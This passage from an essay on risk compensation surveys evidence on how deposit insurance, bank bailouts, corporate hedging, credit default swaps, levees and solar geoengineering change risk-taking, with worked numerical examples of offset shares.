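In *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, the economist Robert Merton (1977) showed how to value such a guarantee by treating it as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price whatever it is worth at the time. If an insured bank's assets fall below what it owes, the owners can in effect hand the assets to the insurer, which repays the depositors in full. The bank therefore holds a put option on its own assets, with the deposits as the fixed price.

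With zero interest, the formula that Acker and Jacewitz take from Merton's work becomes:

G = D × Φ(−d₂) − A × Φ(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

G is the value of the guarantee, A the value of the assets, D the insured deposits and T the time in years. The volatility σ measures how much the value of the assets tends to vary over a year, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95, a volatility of 5% gives d₁ = 1.051 and d₂ = 1.001, so:

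G = (95 × 0.15844) − (100 × 0.14666) = 0.39

If the bank doubles its volatility to 10%, the guarantee is worth 1.89, almost five times as much. The owners' stake rises from 5.39 to 6.89, although the assets are worth no more than before.

An insurer could remove this incentive by charging a premium that rose with the bank's risk. In the example, a fair premium would be 0.41% of deposits at the lower volatility and 1.99% at the higher one. Acker and Jacewitz report that the US federal insurer charged banks between 0.025% and 0.42%. The example shows that a risky bank's fair premium could easily exceed the top rate, though it is not an estimate for real banks.

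In theory, a guarantee could also reduce risk-taking, because it lets a bank borrow cheaply and so makes its license to operate more valuable. Keeley argued in 1990 that a bank with valuable future profits has more to lose by failing, as *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) explains. In the first gamble above, the owners gain 2.5 on average but face a 50% chance of losing their license. If the license is worth more than 5 to them, they will choose the safe loans.

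### Comparing countries

In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak and banks were free to set their own interest rates. The effect was also larger when insurance covered more of depositors' money and when the government ran the scheme. Moral hazard would explain this pattern, since depositors have the least reason to watch their bank when the promise to repay them is generous and credible.

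But governments may introduce deposit insurance because their banks are already becoming riskier. In that case, countries with insurance would have more crises even if insurance didn't make crises more likely. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

*Deposit Insurance Adoption and Bank Risk-Taking*, a 2013 paper, followed the same banks over time and found that their capital fell by about 15% relative to their assets after their country adopted deposit insurance. Their distance from default shrank by the same percentage. The largest banks did not respond, perhaps because they already expected the government to rescue them. Banks that had little capital to begin with did not respond either.

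Other cross-country results are more favorable to insurance. Lambert, Noth and Schüwer, in *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?*, describe research by Gropp and Vesala on 15 European countries in the 1990s, where explicit insurance reduced risk-taking. Without an explicit scheme, a bank's creditors may assume that the government will protect all of them. If a scheme covers only depositors, the other creditors can see that they could lose money, so they have a reason to watch the bank.

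Lambert and colleagues also summarize a study of 96 countries by Anginer and colleagues, which found that banks in countries with explicit deposit insurance were riskier from 2004 to 2006 but safer during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Insurance can encourage risky lending for years before it prevents a run, so a study limited to calm years will miss much of the benefit.

### State insurance in the early United States

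Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits at state-chartered banks. National banks, which held federal charters, could not join. Insured and uninsured banks therefore competed for the same customers under the same local conditions, so comparing them is a better test of the effects of deposit insurance than comparing countries.

*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) compares the balance sheets of individual insured banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota from 1900 to 1920 with those of national banks in the same states. It also uses banks in neighboring states to allow for anything that affected all state-chartered banks in the region. Insurance increased a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%. Insured banks also reduced their cash by about 3.5 percentage points of assets and their capital by 2.6 points, which left them less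 able to survive losses. National banks in the insured states lost about 14% of their deposits.

The study also offers direct evidence that depositors stopped monitoring banks' risk. Uninsured state banks attracted fewer deposits if they had little capital, many loans relative to their assets or a lot of foreclosed property, but once a bank had insurance, these warning signs made almost no difference. Small and recently founded banks gained the most deposits, presumably because insurance made up for their lack of a reputation.

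The laws might have coincided with some other change that favored state banks. Nebraska and South Dakota help test this because both passed their laws in 1909, but Nebraska's did not take effect until 1911 and South Dakota's until 1916. Deposits at their state banks did not jump until the insurance was in force.

Much of the added risk depended on a boom in farming. Crop prices nearly doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the First World War, and insured banks lent heavily to farmers who were expanding production. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute between a third and two-thirds of the effects of insurance to counties whose crops were rising in price. When they left out the war years, the fall in cash was only 0.4 points, but the fall in capital was almost as large as with those years included.

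Prices collapsed after 1920. All the state insurance systems failed during the following decade, and all but the Texas system left depositors with losses. The insurance also did not prevent runs, because the funds were small and had no state guarantee. Calomiris and Jaremski found that deposits and loans fell much more at insured state banks than at uninsured ones. If the purpose was to protect depositors, the schemes may well have backfired, which would mean an offset share above 100%. Lax supervision was partly to blame, so the episode does not show that every insurance system will end this way.

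Felipe Aldunate studied the same period and also found that insured banks attracted more deposits, but he found no increase in risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski think this is because his sample was smaller, with just one year before insurance and one year after. Their explanation is plausible, since much of the response came with the wartime boom.

### German savings banks lose their guarantee

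Governments usually guarantee banks during a crisis, when many other things are changing. Germany's savings banks, which belong to local communities, had long had a public guarantee. Private banks complained that this was unfair competition, and a European lawsuit, rather than a banking crisis, led to a decision in July 2001 to phase the guarantee out.

Gropp and colleagues matched small groups of savings banks, covering all 452 in the main association, to the accounts of more than 87,000 business borrowers. After the decision, the average borrower's credit score was 7.5% better. The average loan was 17.2% smaller, and borrowers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher even though they were safer. Savings banks that had previously lent to the riskiest borrowers changed the most.

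The researchers then compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They measured how far each bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their normal variation, to wipe out its capital. This safety margin rose by about 65% at a typical savings bank and fell by almost half at a typical bank in the other group. The two groups ended up with similar margins, which fits the idea that the guarantee had made the savings banks riskier. But Germany also had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which may have hurt the other banks more for reasons unrelated to the guarantee.

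It is less clear that investors forced the savings banks to change. The extra interest that investors required on savings bank bonds rose only from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the announcement. The increase shows investors noticed the decision, but it seems too small to explain such a large change in lending. Managers may have changed their lending because they knew their banks could now fail.

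*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same banks. It argues that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose because the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks to which they were tied, had also lost their guarantees and passed on the cost. The savings banks' licenses became less valuable, and they took more risk, as Keeley's argument predicts. Gropp and colleagues have the advantage of detailed evidence on who received loans, but the disagreement makes the German case weaker support for moral hazard than their results alone would suggest.

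### American rescues in 2008 and 2023

In October 2008 the US government began buying shares in banks to steady the financial system, eventually investing $205 billion. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) tracked 521 publicly traded banks, excluding the 17 largest. Of these banks, 416 applied for the money. Regulators approved 329, of which 278 took the money and 51 turned it down.

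Duchin and Sosyura compared banks that the government approved for bailout money with similar banks that it refused. Approved banks did not lend more overall, but they lent to riskier customers. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the refused banks. They also held 6.8% more in risky securities and 11.2% less in safe ones.

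The new money made the approved banks look safer. Compared with the refused banks, their capital rose by 13.6% relative to assets, but their risk of default also rose, by 21.4%. The extra capital should have reduced the risk of default if the banks had changed nothing else, so the offset share was above 100%. Regulators' capital ratios did not reflect the change because the banks mostly switched to riskier loans and securities within the same broad class, such as from safe mortgages to risky ones.

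These figures measure the gap between approved and refused banks. Risky mortgages became a larger share of new lending at approved banks and a smaller share at refused ones, so part of the gap comes from refused banks becoming more cautious. The government also did not choose banks at random, and it might have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura used the fact that banks near the districts of politicians on the relevant House committees were more likely to be approved, and they found similar results.

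Del Viva and colleagues later studied a much longer period, from 1980 to 2014. According to Esade's *Risky business*, they also found that bailouts encouraged rescued banks to take risks, and they warned that the banks' shares had come to resemble lottery tickets.

In March 2023, after runs on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, the US government protected all of their depositors, including those with far more than the insured limit of $250,000. The banks' owners lost their investment, so the rescue did not reward them for gambling as a bailout of shareholders would. Large depositors elsewhere may still have concluded that they need not watch their banks. This effect is hard to measure because the news reached every American bank at once, leaving no obvious comparison group like the national banks of the 1910s or the refused applicants of 2008.

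### Capital rules and supervision

Making the owners put up more of their own money weakens the incentive to gamble. In the earlier example, suppose they supply 10 of the 100 and depositors supply 90. The gamble that pays 110 or 90 now leaves the owners with 20 or nothing. Their average is 10, the same as with safe loans, so they have no reason to take it. Merton's formula shows a similar pattern:

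| Insured deposits (assets of 100) | Value of guarantee at 5% volatility | Value at 10% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.39 | 1.89 |
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Doubling the volatility is worth 1.50 to the owners of the first bank and 0.68 to the owners of the second, so more capital reduces the reward for taking risk but does not remove it.

Lambert and colleagues found some evidence of this. In October 2008 the United States raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000, which increased insured deposits from about $4.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Insured deposits rose more at banks that had many accounts between the two limits. The researchers compared 671 banks where insured deposits rose a lot with 671 similar banks where they rose little. The first group moved further into commercial real estate, a risky kind of lending, and became more likely to default. The increase in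 risk came from banks with little capital, while well-capitalized banks did not become riskier.

That result supports capital rules but doesn't prove that they work, because nobody assigned the banks' capital at random. Cautious managers may both hold more capital and avoid risky loans. If so, forcing a reckless bank to hold more capital would help less than the comparison suggests. The 2008 bailout also shows that banks can satisfy a capital rule and still take more risk within each category of loan.

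Supervisors can look for risks that the ratios miss, but they have to do so continually. Lambert and colleagues describe Grossman's study of savings institutions in Milwaukee and Chicago in the 1930s. Newly insured institutions at first took less risk than uninsured ones, possibly because the insurer had examined them before admitting them. After five years, they were taking more risk than the uninsured ones. In a theoretical paper by Kanatas, which Duchin and Sosyura summarize, a bank whose premiums depend on periodic inspections can cut its risk before each one and raise it again afterward.

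The effect of a rescue on risk-taking also depends on its terms. Duchin and Sosyura contrast the American program with one in Germany, where regulators forced the weakest 7% of banks to accept new capital. Berger and colleagues found that those banks generally took less risk afterward. An American bank that won approval learned that the government considered it worth saving, whereas a German bank learned that it was in trouble and that regulators would be watching. But the German measures had little effect during financial crises, when governments are most likely to use them.

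Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001) concluded from such evidence that countries should repair weak supervision before adopting explicit insurance. Good supervision might explain some of the cases in which insurance did no visible harm. Karels and McClatchey, for example, found no evidence that American credit unions took more risk after gaining federal insurance in the 1970s.

### Why banks respond more than drivers

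An insured bank meets all four of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. Its managers know about the insurance, notice that deposits have become easier to attract, can profit from risk and decide which loans to make. Most drivers meet only some of these conditions. Banks also employ people to calculate whether a risk is worth taking, so the objection that drivers can't perceive tiny changes in danger applies less to banks.

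A more important difference is who bears the loss. A driver who relies too much on a seat belt may die in the resulting crash. A bank's owners can lose only what they invested, and the insurer or the taxpayer covers the rest. Competition also pushes banks to take risks, as it does stock-car drivers. In American states with deposit insurance, cautious national banks lost deposits to banks that were taking more risk. Ordinary commuters don't face this kind of competition.

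Moral hazard appears to explain most of banks' response to bailouts. In Duchin and Sosyura's study, approved banks that never took the money increased their risk about as much as those that did. These banks had no extra capital to make them safer, but they had more reason to expect help in the future. The increase was larger at big banks, which the government is more likely to rescue again. Approved banks also favored investments that would do badly in a general downturn, when governments are most willing to step in.

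This evidence is limited because only 51 banks turned the money down, and approval alone may have reassured their creditors and made those banks slightly safer.

The division is harder to make for deposit insurance, because joining a scheme both protects a bank from runs and gives it someone to pay for its losses. The results of Lambert and colleagues point toward moral hazard. They found that the response came mostly from banks with little capital, as Merton's theory predicts. If banks had mainly been responding to a lower danger of runs, we might expect well-capitalized banks to have taken more risk too. But those banks may have feared runs less in the first place, so this test isn't decisive.

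No study of these guarantees has measured how much risk banks would take if insurance prevented runs but owners still had to pay for every bad loan. The large increases in risk-taking in banking are therefore a poor guide to how people behave when a safety measure works and they still bear the full consequences of failure.

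## Hedging by firms and banks

A firm that hedges pays someone else to take over a risk. Imagine a gas company that earns $40 million in a normal year but only $10 million when the winter is mild, which happens one year in five. It owes $20 million a year in interest, which its earnings don't cover in a mild year. For $7 million a year, it can buy a contract that pays $30 million whenever the winter is mild. With the contract, it has $33 million every year before interest.

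The contract costs $1 million a year more than it pays out on average, so by itself it makes the company safer but slightly poorer. But the steadier income lets the company borrow to build a plant, and the loan adds $25 million to its yearly interest. The plant earns $30 million in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth, when it breaks down.

| Choice | Average yearly profit after interest | Chance of falling short |
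|---|---|---|
| No contract, no plant | $14 million | 20% |
| Contract, no plant | $13 million | 0% |
| Contract and plant | $15 million | 10% |
| Plant, no contract | $16 million | 28% |

The contract alone could have cut the chance of falling short by 20 percentage points. With the plant, the chance falls by only 10 points, so the offset share is 50%. In exchange for the lost safety, the company earns more than it did at the start. It would earn even more on average by building the plant without the contract, but lenders might refuse to finance a company that falls short so often.

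Hedging is a cleaner test of risk compensation than deposit insurance because the gas company pays for its protection and the payout depends only on the weather. The company can't collect more by being careless or because its plant breaks down. Some moral hazard remains because lenders would lose money if the company went bankrupt, but they can charge for that risk.

### American utilities and the weather

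Economists traditionally thought that hedging added nothing to the value of a large public company, because gains and losses on hedging contracts roughly cancel out over time and shareholders can spread their own risks by owning many companies (Andrews, 2013, *In Defense of 'Weapons of Financial Mass Destruction'*). Comparing firms that hedge with firms that don't is a poor test of this view, because firms choose whether to hedge and the two groups may differ in other ways.

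Perez-Gonzalez and Yun (2013), in *Risk Management and Firm Value*, found a better comparison among gas and electricity companies. Contracts that pay out for unusual temperatures first appeared in 1997 and protected some of these companies much more than others. *Controlling for the weather* (Chapla 2012) contrasts San Diego, where the weather is always mild, with Minnesota, where it varies greatly from year to year, so a Minnesota utility had a lot to gain from the new contracts and a San Diego utility very little.

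The researchers used data on 203 companies from 1960 to 2007. To predict which companies would hedge, they used how much the weather had affected each company's cash flow before 1997, when none of them could have bought a contract. This largely avoids self-selection, because a company's past exposure to the weather doesn't depend on how ambitious its managers are today.

The most exposed utilities were the most likely to buy the contracts, and their cash flow became steadier. They also borrowed more and spent more on equipment, apparently because they needed less money in reserve for bad weather. Their market value rose by at least 6% relative to the accounting value of their assets. Yun attributes part of the gain to projects the companies would otherwise have had to pass up, since banks are reluctant to lend when cash flow is low. Another part came from lower taxes, because companies can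 deduct interest payments.

This is good evidence that firms respond to greater safety by taking other risks. However, many American states were deregulating electricity at about the same time, which would distort the comparison if deregulation affected weather-exposed utilities differently from others.

A rise in market value also doesn't show how much of the added safety the utilities gave up, but the interest banks charged them gives some indication. *Risk management and private debt contracts*, by Do, Nguyen and Vu, found that energy companies paid 0.21 percentage points less on bank loans after they hedged with weather contracts. If the extra borrowing had used up all the added safety, lenders would have had no reason to charge less. But companies that hedged were also more willing to pledge collateral and accept stricter loan conditions, which also protect the lender.

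### Can selling risk make a bank riskier?

Banks can hedge by trading loans. For example, a bank that has lent heavily to oil companies can sell some of those loans and buy loans to farmers, so a fall in the oil price will hurt it less. Cebenoyan and Strahan (2004), in *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Lending at Banks*, studied American banks that both bought and sold business loans, which suggests they were managing risk rather than just changing how much they lent. These banks held less capital than others, and risky business loans made up a larger share of their assets. An earlier draft of the paper found that these banks also held less in assets they could quickly turn into cash.

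The comparison can't show that loan trading caused these differences, since a bank that wants to lend to businesses has more reason to trade business loans. But the differences fit the idea that banks use hedging to lend more instead of keeping all the added safety.

Credit derivatives let a bank pass on the risk of a loan without selling it. The most common kind is the credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a named borrower fails to repay. Norvald Instefjord modeled the effect on banks in 2005. Van Ofwegen, Verschoor and Zwinkels (2012) explain in *The Effect of Credit Derivatives on Financial Stability* that the result depends on the elasticity of the loan market, or how strongly the amount of lending responds to its price. Banks pursue new loans more aggressively when they know they can pass on the risk. If the market is very elastic,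 they can expand their lending so much that they end up with more risk than before.

Suppose a bank has lent 100 and a new contract lets it pass on 40% of the risk on every loan. If its lending stays the same, it keeps a risk of 60. If lending grows to 110, it keeps 66, so the offset share is 15%. If lending doubles to 200, it keeps 120, which is more than it started with, and the offset share is 150%.

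Wagner (2005), in *Credit Derivatives, the Liquidity of Bank Assets, and Banking Stability*, reached a more pessimistic result. In Wagner's model, an unregulated bank chooses its chance of failure by weighing the higher profits from risky lending against the cost of a run by its depositors. The effect of being able to sell loans more easily depends on when the bank can do it:

- In normal times, easier sales let the bank shed risk but don't change the chance of failure that suits it best. It makes new loans until it is back at that level, so the offset share is exactly 100%.
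- In a crisis, easier sales also make a run less costly for the bank. It therefore chooses a higher chance of failure than before, and the offset share is above 100%.

The first case resembles Wilde's risk homeostasis, but the bank sets its target level of risk by calculating profit, and the target changes when failure costs the bank less. The model also includes some moral hazard, because the owners can lose only what they invested. Wagner's model shows that full compensation is possible, but it can't measure how much real banks compensate.

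### Evidence from credit default swaps

Cheaper hedging seems to increase lending. In 2009, the industry standardized credit default swaps, which made them cheaper for banks that don't deal in them. *CDS and Credit* (2025) reports that these banks then hedged more effectively and lent more, relative to dealer banks, to the firms affected. An earlier version of the paper, based on German lending records, found that only banks that had already hedged properly took more risk. But the response may be narrow. In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Hirtle found that banks that used more credit derivatives mainly offered large companies longer loans and lower interest margins, with less effect on the amount they lent.

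It is harder to tell whether the extra lending cancels the protection. Van Ofwegen and colleagues examined 20 of Europe's largest banks from 2001 to 2008. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's credit derivatives raised its probability of default by 8.5 to 18.2% of its previous level, depending on how they measured that probability. The result was statistically significant for two of their three measures. But they counted all of a bank's contracts, including those in which it sold protection and so took on risk. Their results therefore don't show that buying protection makes a bank less safe.

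*Active risk management and banking stability* (Silva Buston, 2016) found partial compensation among American banks. Those that actively managed credit risk had riskier balance sheets but were less likely to become insolvent in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. *Financial innovation and bank behavior* (Norden, Silva Buston and Wagner, 2014) found that banks with larger positions in credit derivatives cut lending less during that crisis and consistently wrote off fewer bad loans. *Credit Default Swaps and Bank Safety* (Brigida) found a similar benefit in the COVID-19 crisis, when banks that had bought more protection than they sold added less to their reserves for bad loans. Well-run banks may be more likely to hedge, which would make hedging look more protective than it is.

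The reason for buying protection also seems to matter. Regulators require less capital against a loan when the bank has insured it, so a bank can buy credit default swaps to satisfy a capital rule. Shan, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Credit Default Swaps and Bank Regulatory Capital*, found that banks that did this made riskier loans. These banks earned more in normal times but did worse in crises and asked for more government support. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, they also lent more to borrowers with junk credit ratings. They may have bought the swaps because they already wanted to take more risk.

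More recent evidence shows that banks readily use swaps in this way. In *Banks and capital requirements*, Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that lets each country raise the capital banks must hold against loans to firms there. They compared the same bank's loans to similar firms in different countries between 2017 and 2024. When a country raised its requirement by one percentage point, the uninsured share of a loan fell by about 53 points.

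That is a very large response, but it doesn't prove that the banks became riskier. A bank that insures a loan with a swap sheds risk, provided the seller of the swap can pay. Regulators raised the requirement to make banks hold more capital, and the concern is that banks can use swaps to avoid doing so. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how good the insurance is and what they do with the capital they save.

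Some hedges make a bank less safe even if it takes no new risks. *Credit Risk Transfer and Bank Insolvency Risk* shows that this can happen when a bank passes on only the largest losses and keeps the first ones. A bank with capital of 5 that bears the first 10 of any losses on its loans would fail before the protection paid anything, but it would still have to pay for the protection every year. Researchers who found more failures among such banks could easily mistake the effect of a badly designed hedge for risk compensation.

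### Efficient and mistaken compensation

Compensation is efficient when the benefits of the extra risk outweigh its expected harm and the people taking the risk understand how large the total risk is. It is mistaken when they overestimate how well they are protected, as AI developers might if they held false beliefs about safety. The utilities probably compensated efficiently, since their owners gained and their lenders charged them less. Pérez-González told Andrews that hedging lets firms concentrate on "the risks they are in business to take", such as building power plants, instead of gambling on the weather.

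The same decision by the gas company's managers can be good or bad, depending on how reliably the seller of their contract can pay. Suppose the seller has made the same promise to every gas company in the region and runs out of money in half of all mild winters. If the company's behavior didn't change, the contract would then cut the chance of falling short from 20% to 10%. With the plant, the chance is 19%, so the offset share is 90%. If the seller can never pay, the chance rises to 28% and average profit falls from $14 million to $9 million.

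Many banks made this mistake before 2008. CFO magazine reported that, by the third quarter of 2002, banks worldwide had used credit derivatives to move $97 billion of credit risk out of the industry. The rating agency Fitch thought this was one reason banks' loans had held up well despite record corporate defaults. Its chief credit officer said credit derivatives let banks make more loans. Wagner notes that regulators largely welcomed the new market too.

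Banks later relied on credit default swaps to protect against losses on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. House prices then fell across the United States, and many of the insured mortgages defaulted at the same time. The insurance company AIG had sold more of this protection than it could pay out on, and the US government had to rescue it. Andrews writes that overconfidence had left the financial industry with far more total risk than if nobody had hedged. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what banks would have done without the swaps. Overconfidence was also only part of the problem, since a bank that bought swaps to satisfy a capital rule could profit without believing that they made it safer.

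High profits don't show in advance whether risk compensation is efficient or mistaken, because both are profitable until the protection has to work. Experience with the protection is a better guide. Utilities have long temperature records, and each new winter shows whether their contracts pay out as expected. Banks had no comparable experience with credit default swaps, because house prices had not fallen nationwide since the market for the swaps had grown large.

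### Budgets and risk limits

Risk compensation by companies tends to be deliberate, because a company that wants to take more risk usually has to approve a loan or a budget, whereas a driver who feels safer may speed up without deciding to. For *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Risk Management*, Giambona, Graham and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 risk managers around the world. Almost 90% of those outside finance said their firms hedged to increase expected cash flow. If the hedging contracts roughly break even, the increase has to come from what the hedge allows the firm to do, or from bets on which way prices will move. Andrews reports that such bets are often costly.

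Boards also seem to take the added safety into account when they set executive pay. *Corporate hedging and the design of incentive compensation contracts* reports that after weather contracts became available, chief executives of weather-exposed firms received less pay and fewer incentives tied to the share price. The researchers attribute the lower pay to the executives' reduced exposure to risk.

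Risk limits can make compensation almost automatic. Suppose a bank allows its lending department to risk losing no more than 100 in a bad year, and the department is already at the limit. The department then buys protection that cuts the possible loss to 60. If managers approve new loans until the possible loss is back at 100, the offset share is 100%. The limit works like the target in Wilde's theory, but the bank has written it down, so the objection that nobody can measure the target doesn't apply. Managers might not use all the extra room, especially if they can't find enough good borrowers. The board can also keep some of the added safety by lowering the limit when it approves the hedge.

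A limit restrains only the risk that the bank measures. If the protection in this example were worthless, the bank would still report a possible loss of 100 but could lose 140.

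## Levees, climate engineering and the behavior of governments

A bank that hedges and then lends more makes both decisions itself, but flood protection usually involves several groups. A national government pays for a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off low-lying land. A town then allows houses behind it, developers build them and families move in. Each group may act sensibly given what the others do, yet together they can give up much of the safety the levee added.

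The geographer Gilbert White described this problem in a 1942 dissertation. According to *Water Resources People and Issues* (Reuss, 1993), an oral history for the US Army Corps of Engineers, White showed that levees and dams can increase flood damage when people build on the land these structures are supposed to protect. He wanted governments to make more use of zoning and floodproof buildings. According to Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks*, a team led by White later found that average yearly flood losses in American towns had kept rising since 1936 despite $4 billion spent on protection. But the country was also growing and getting richer, so the rising losses don't prove that levees attracted the new buildings.

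### How fewer floods can cause larger losses

Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years and does $50,000 of damage to each. Engineers build a levee that only a once-in-a-century flood can overtop. When that happens, the water is deeper and does $200,000 of damage to each house. The average loss then depends on how many houses stand behind the levee:

| Protection | Houses | Loss in one flood | Average yearly loss |
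|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Levee | 100 | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Levee | 150 | $30 million | $300,000 |
| Levee | 300 | $60 million | $600,000 |

With the original 100 houses, the levee cuts average losses by 60%. With 300 houses, average losses are 20% higher than before the levee, even though floods are a tenth as frequent, so the offset share seems to be 133%.

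That figure is wrong if the town was growing anyway. If it would have reached 200 houses without the levee, those houses would have lost $1 million a year on average, while the 300 houses behind the levee lose $600,000. The levee therefore cuts losses by 40% instead of the expected 60%, and the offset share is only 33%.

A levee can also make some existing houses less safe, even if nobody builds new ones. According to UC Davis, the Sny Island levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farms. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would without it, because a levee failure is so destructive. That added risk comes from the design of the protection, not from risk compensation.

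### Growth behind new levees

The clearest evidence that levees encourage home building comes from Georgic and Klaiber's *A Flood of Construction* (2022). They compared how the pace of building changed in areas with new levees and in areas with none, to account for growth common to both. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

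Building 50% faster raises the number of houses at risk by less than 50%, because many houses were there already. In the example, a town that would have added 100 houses adds 150 and ends up with 250. Average losses are then $500,000 a year instead of $1 million, so the offset share is 17%. Georgic and Klaiber also describe the likely effect as a partial offset. Their estimate would be too high if engineers tended to put levees where they expected a building boom.

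Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied the Flood Control Act of 1936, which led to levees protecting about 5% of American land. They followed city neighborhoods from 1940 to 2010 and compared protected neighborhoods with others in the same county and year, allowing for lasting differences between neighborhoods. They also compared neighborhoods just inside and just outside the edge of the protected areas, where the official status changes abruptly but the danger of flooding usually does not.

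House values behind levees had risen by about 15% relative to other neighborhoods by 1960, and the gain later shrank to about 9%. Some of this was catching up, since these neighborhoods had started out cheaper. The population results are less clear. In the county comparison, protected neighborhoods had more people and homes for about four decades but fewer by 2000. The comparisons near the levee boundary mostly showed lasting growth. Higher prices alone don't mean a flood would do more damage, because part of a house's price is the land, which remains after a flood.

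The response also varies by place. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, used property records to compare several American counties. In Des Moines County, Iowa, homes behind levees stayed at about 0.6% of total residential value. In Natomas, a low-lying part of Sacramento, the number of homes tripled between 2000 and 2014. At Haikey Creek, near Tulsa, the houses were built before the levee. Demand for housing probably explains much of the variation, since developers have little reason to build where few people want to live, even behind a levee.

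Reviews of the research make the effect look more certain than it is. Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, examined 56 case studies and judged that about 70% provided conclusive evidence that protection had increased risk. Only about 5% found that the effect was absent or that something had reduced it. But 43% of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were in danger. Fusinato and colleagues point out that growth in these numbers can't prove the effect by itself, because it doesn't show whether residents felt safer or prepared less. Researchers may also be more likely to study places where they already suspect a problem.

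Most of the growth in Europe's flood losses seems to have causes other than extra building behind levees. In *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) modeled how 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020 would have turned out if conditions had stayed as they were in 1950. Economic losses rose from €37 billion in the 1950s to €71 billion in the 2010s, but fell by about two-thirds relative to the size of the economy. Regional economic growth almost quadrupled the losses. Local changes in land use and in the mix of industries, which would include extra building behind levees, added only 6%.

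The 6% is an average, so growth behind particular levees could have been rapid. But Paprotny and colleagues also found that people became better prepared as defenses improved. Better warnings, precautions by householders and changes in the kinds of buildings at risk reduced economic losses by 63%. If Europeans had relied on their flood defenses and neglected everything else, the reduction should have been much smaller.

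*New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a global model with less encouraging results. Over the past four decades, towns expanded much faster behind levees than in unprotected areas. Population growth largely canceled the levees' benefit, leaving about as many people affected by floods as in earlier decades without levees. As in the example, though, much of that growth would have happened anyway, so the result does not imply an offset share of nearly 100%.

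### Why governments overbuild

A government may want to keep people off a floodplain and still end up protecting those who settle there. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in 1977, in a passage that Ouazad and Kahn quote. It may be best for nobody to build on the floodplain, but once houses are there, a levee is worth its cost, so a later government will build one. People who foresee this build the houses, whatever the current government says. This is partly moral hazard, as with bank rescues, because taxpayers pay for the protection and landowners benefit.

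Ouazad and Kahn simulated the effect of a binding promise by the government. A government that can commit itself builds levees but lets them gradually decay, so fewer people expect lasting protection. Without that commitment, it builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. These results come from a model, but they show how public risk can grow without any official deciding that more risk is acceptable.

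Missouri's recent history fits the theory. In 1993, floods in the American Midwest killed 50 people and broke or overtopped more than 1,000 levees. Officials then paid to move some communities to higher ground. But by 2008, the state had authorized more than $2 billion of new development in areas that had been underwater, according to Route Fifty's *As Flood Risks Increase, It's Time to Recognize the Limits of Levees* (2019).

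Some levees are built to encourage growth. In CapRadio's *Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage* (2016), geologist Nicholas Pinter says that the levees around Natomas were meant to encourage billions of dollars of construction. Developers profited, while residents and taxpayers bear the long-term risk. Because this construction was deliberate policy, it would be misleading to call it an unintended consequence of the levees.

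Government rules can also remove other precautions. Longenecker explains that when the federal flood insurance program accredits a levee, homeowners behind it no longer have to buy flood insurance and builders no longer have to meet the stricter standards for flood zones. ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes a similar effect at the edge of official flood zones. Building just outside the line is cheaper because the requirements stop there, so houses cluster there even though the danger continues past the line.

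### Solar geoengineering and emission cuts

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying particles high in the atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, and critics fear that the prospect of a technical fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They usually call this moral hazard, but if the technology works, it reduces the harm itself, so emitting more because of it would be risk compensation. Nobody has used it on a large scale, so researchers can test only how people respond to the idea, which may make them feel safer but does not protect them.

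*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* reports an experiment with 2,284 Americans chosen to represent the population. The researchers gave some of them information about solar geoengineering and gave the rest none. They recorded donations to climate charities and clicks on links to climate petitions, and asked about support for a carbon tax and plans to reduce emissions. They found no significant decline among people who received the information. A test of whether the two groups were nearly the same also supported the absence of an effect, which is stronger evidence than a lack of statistical significance alone.

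In a much larger experiment on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air also mostly had no effect on support for a large American environmental charity. The exceptions were messages that used extreme wording or came from extreme messengers.

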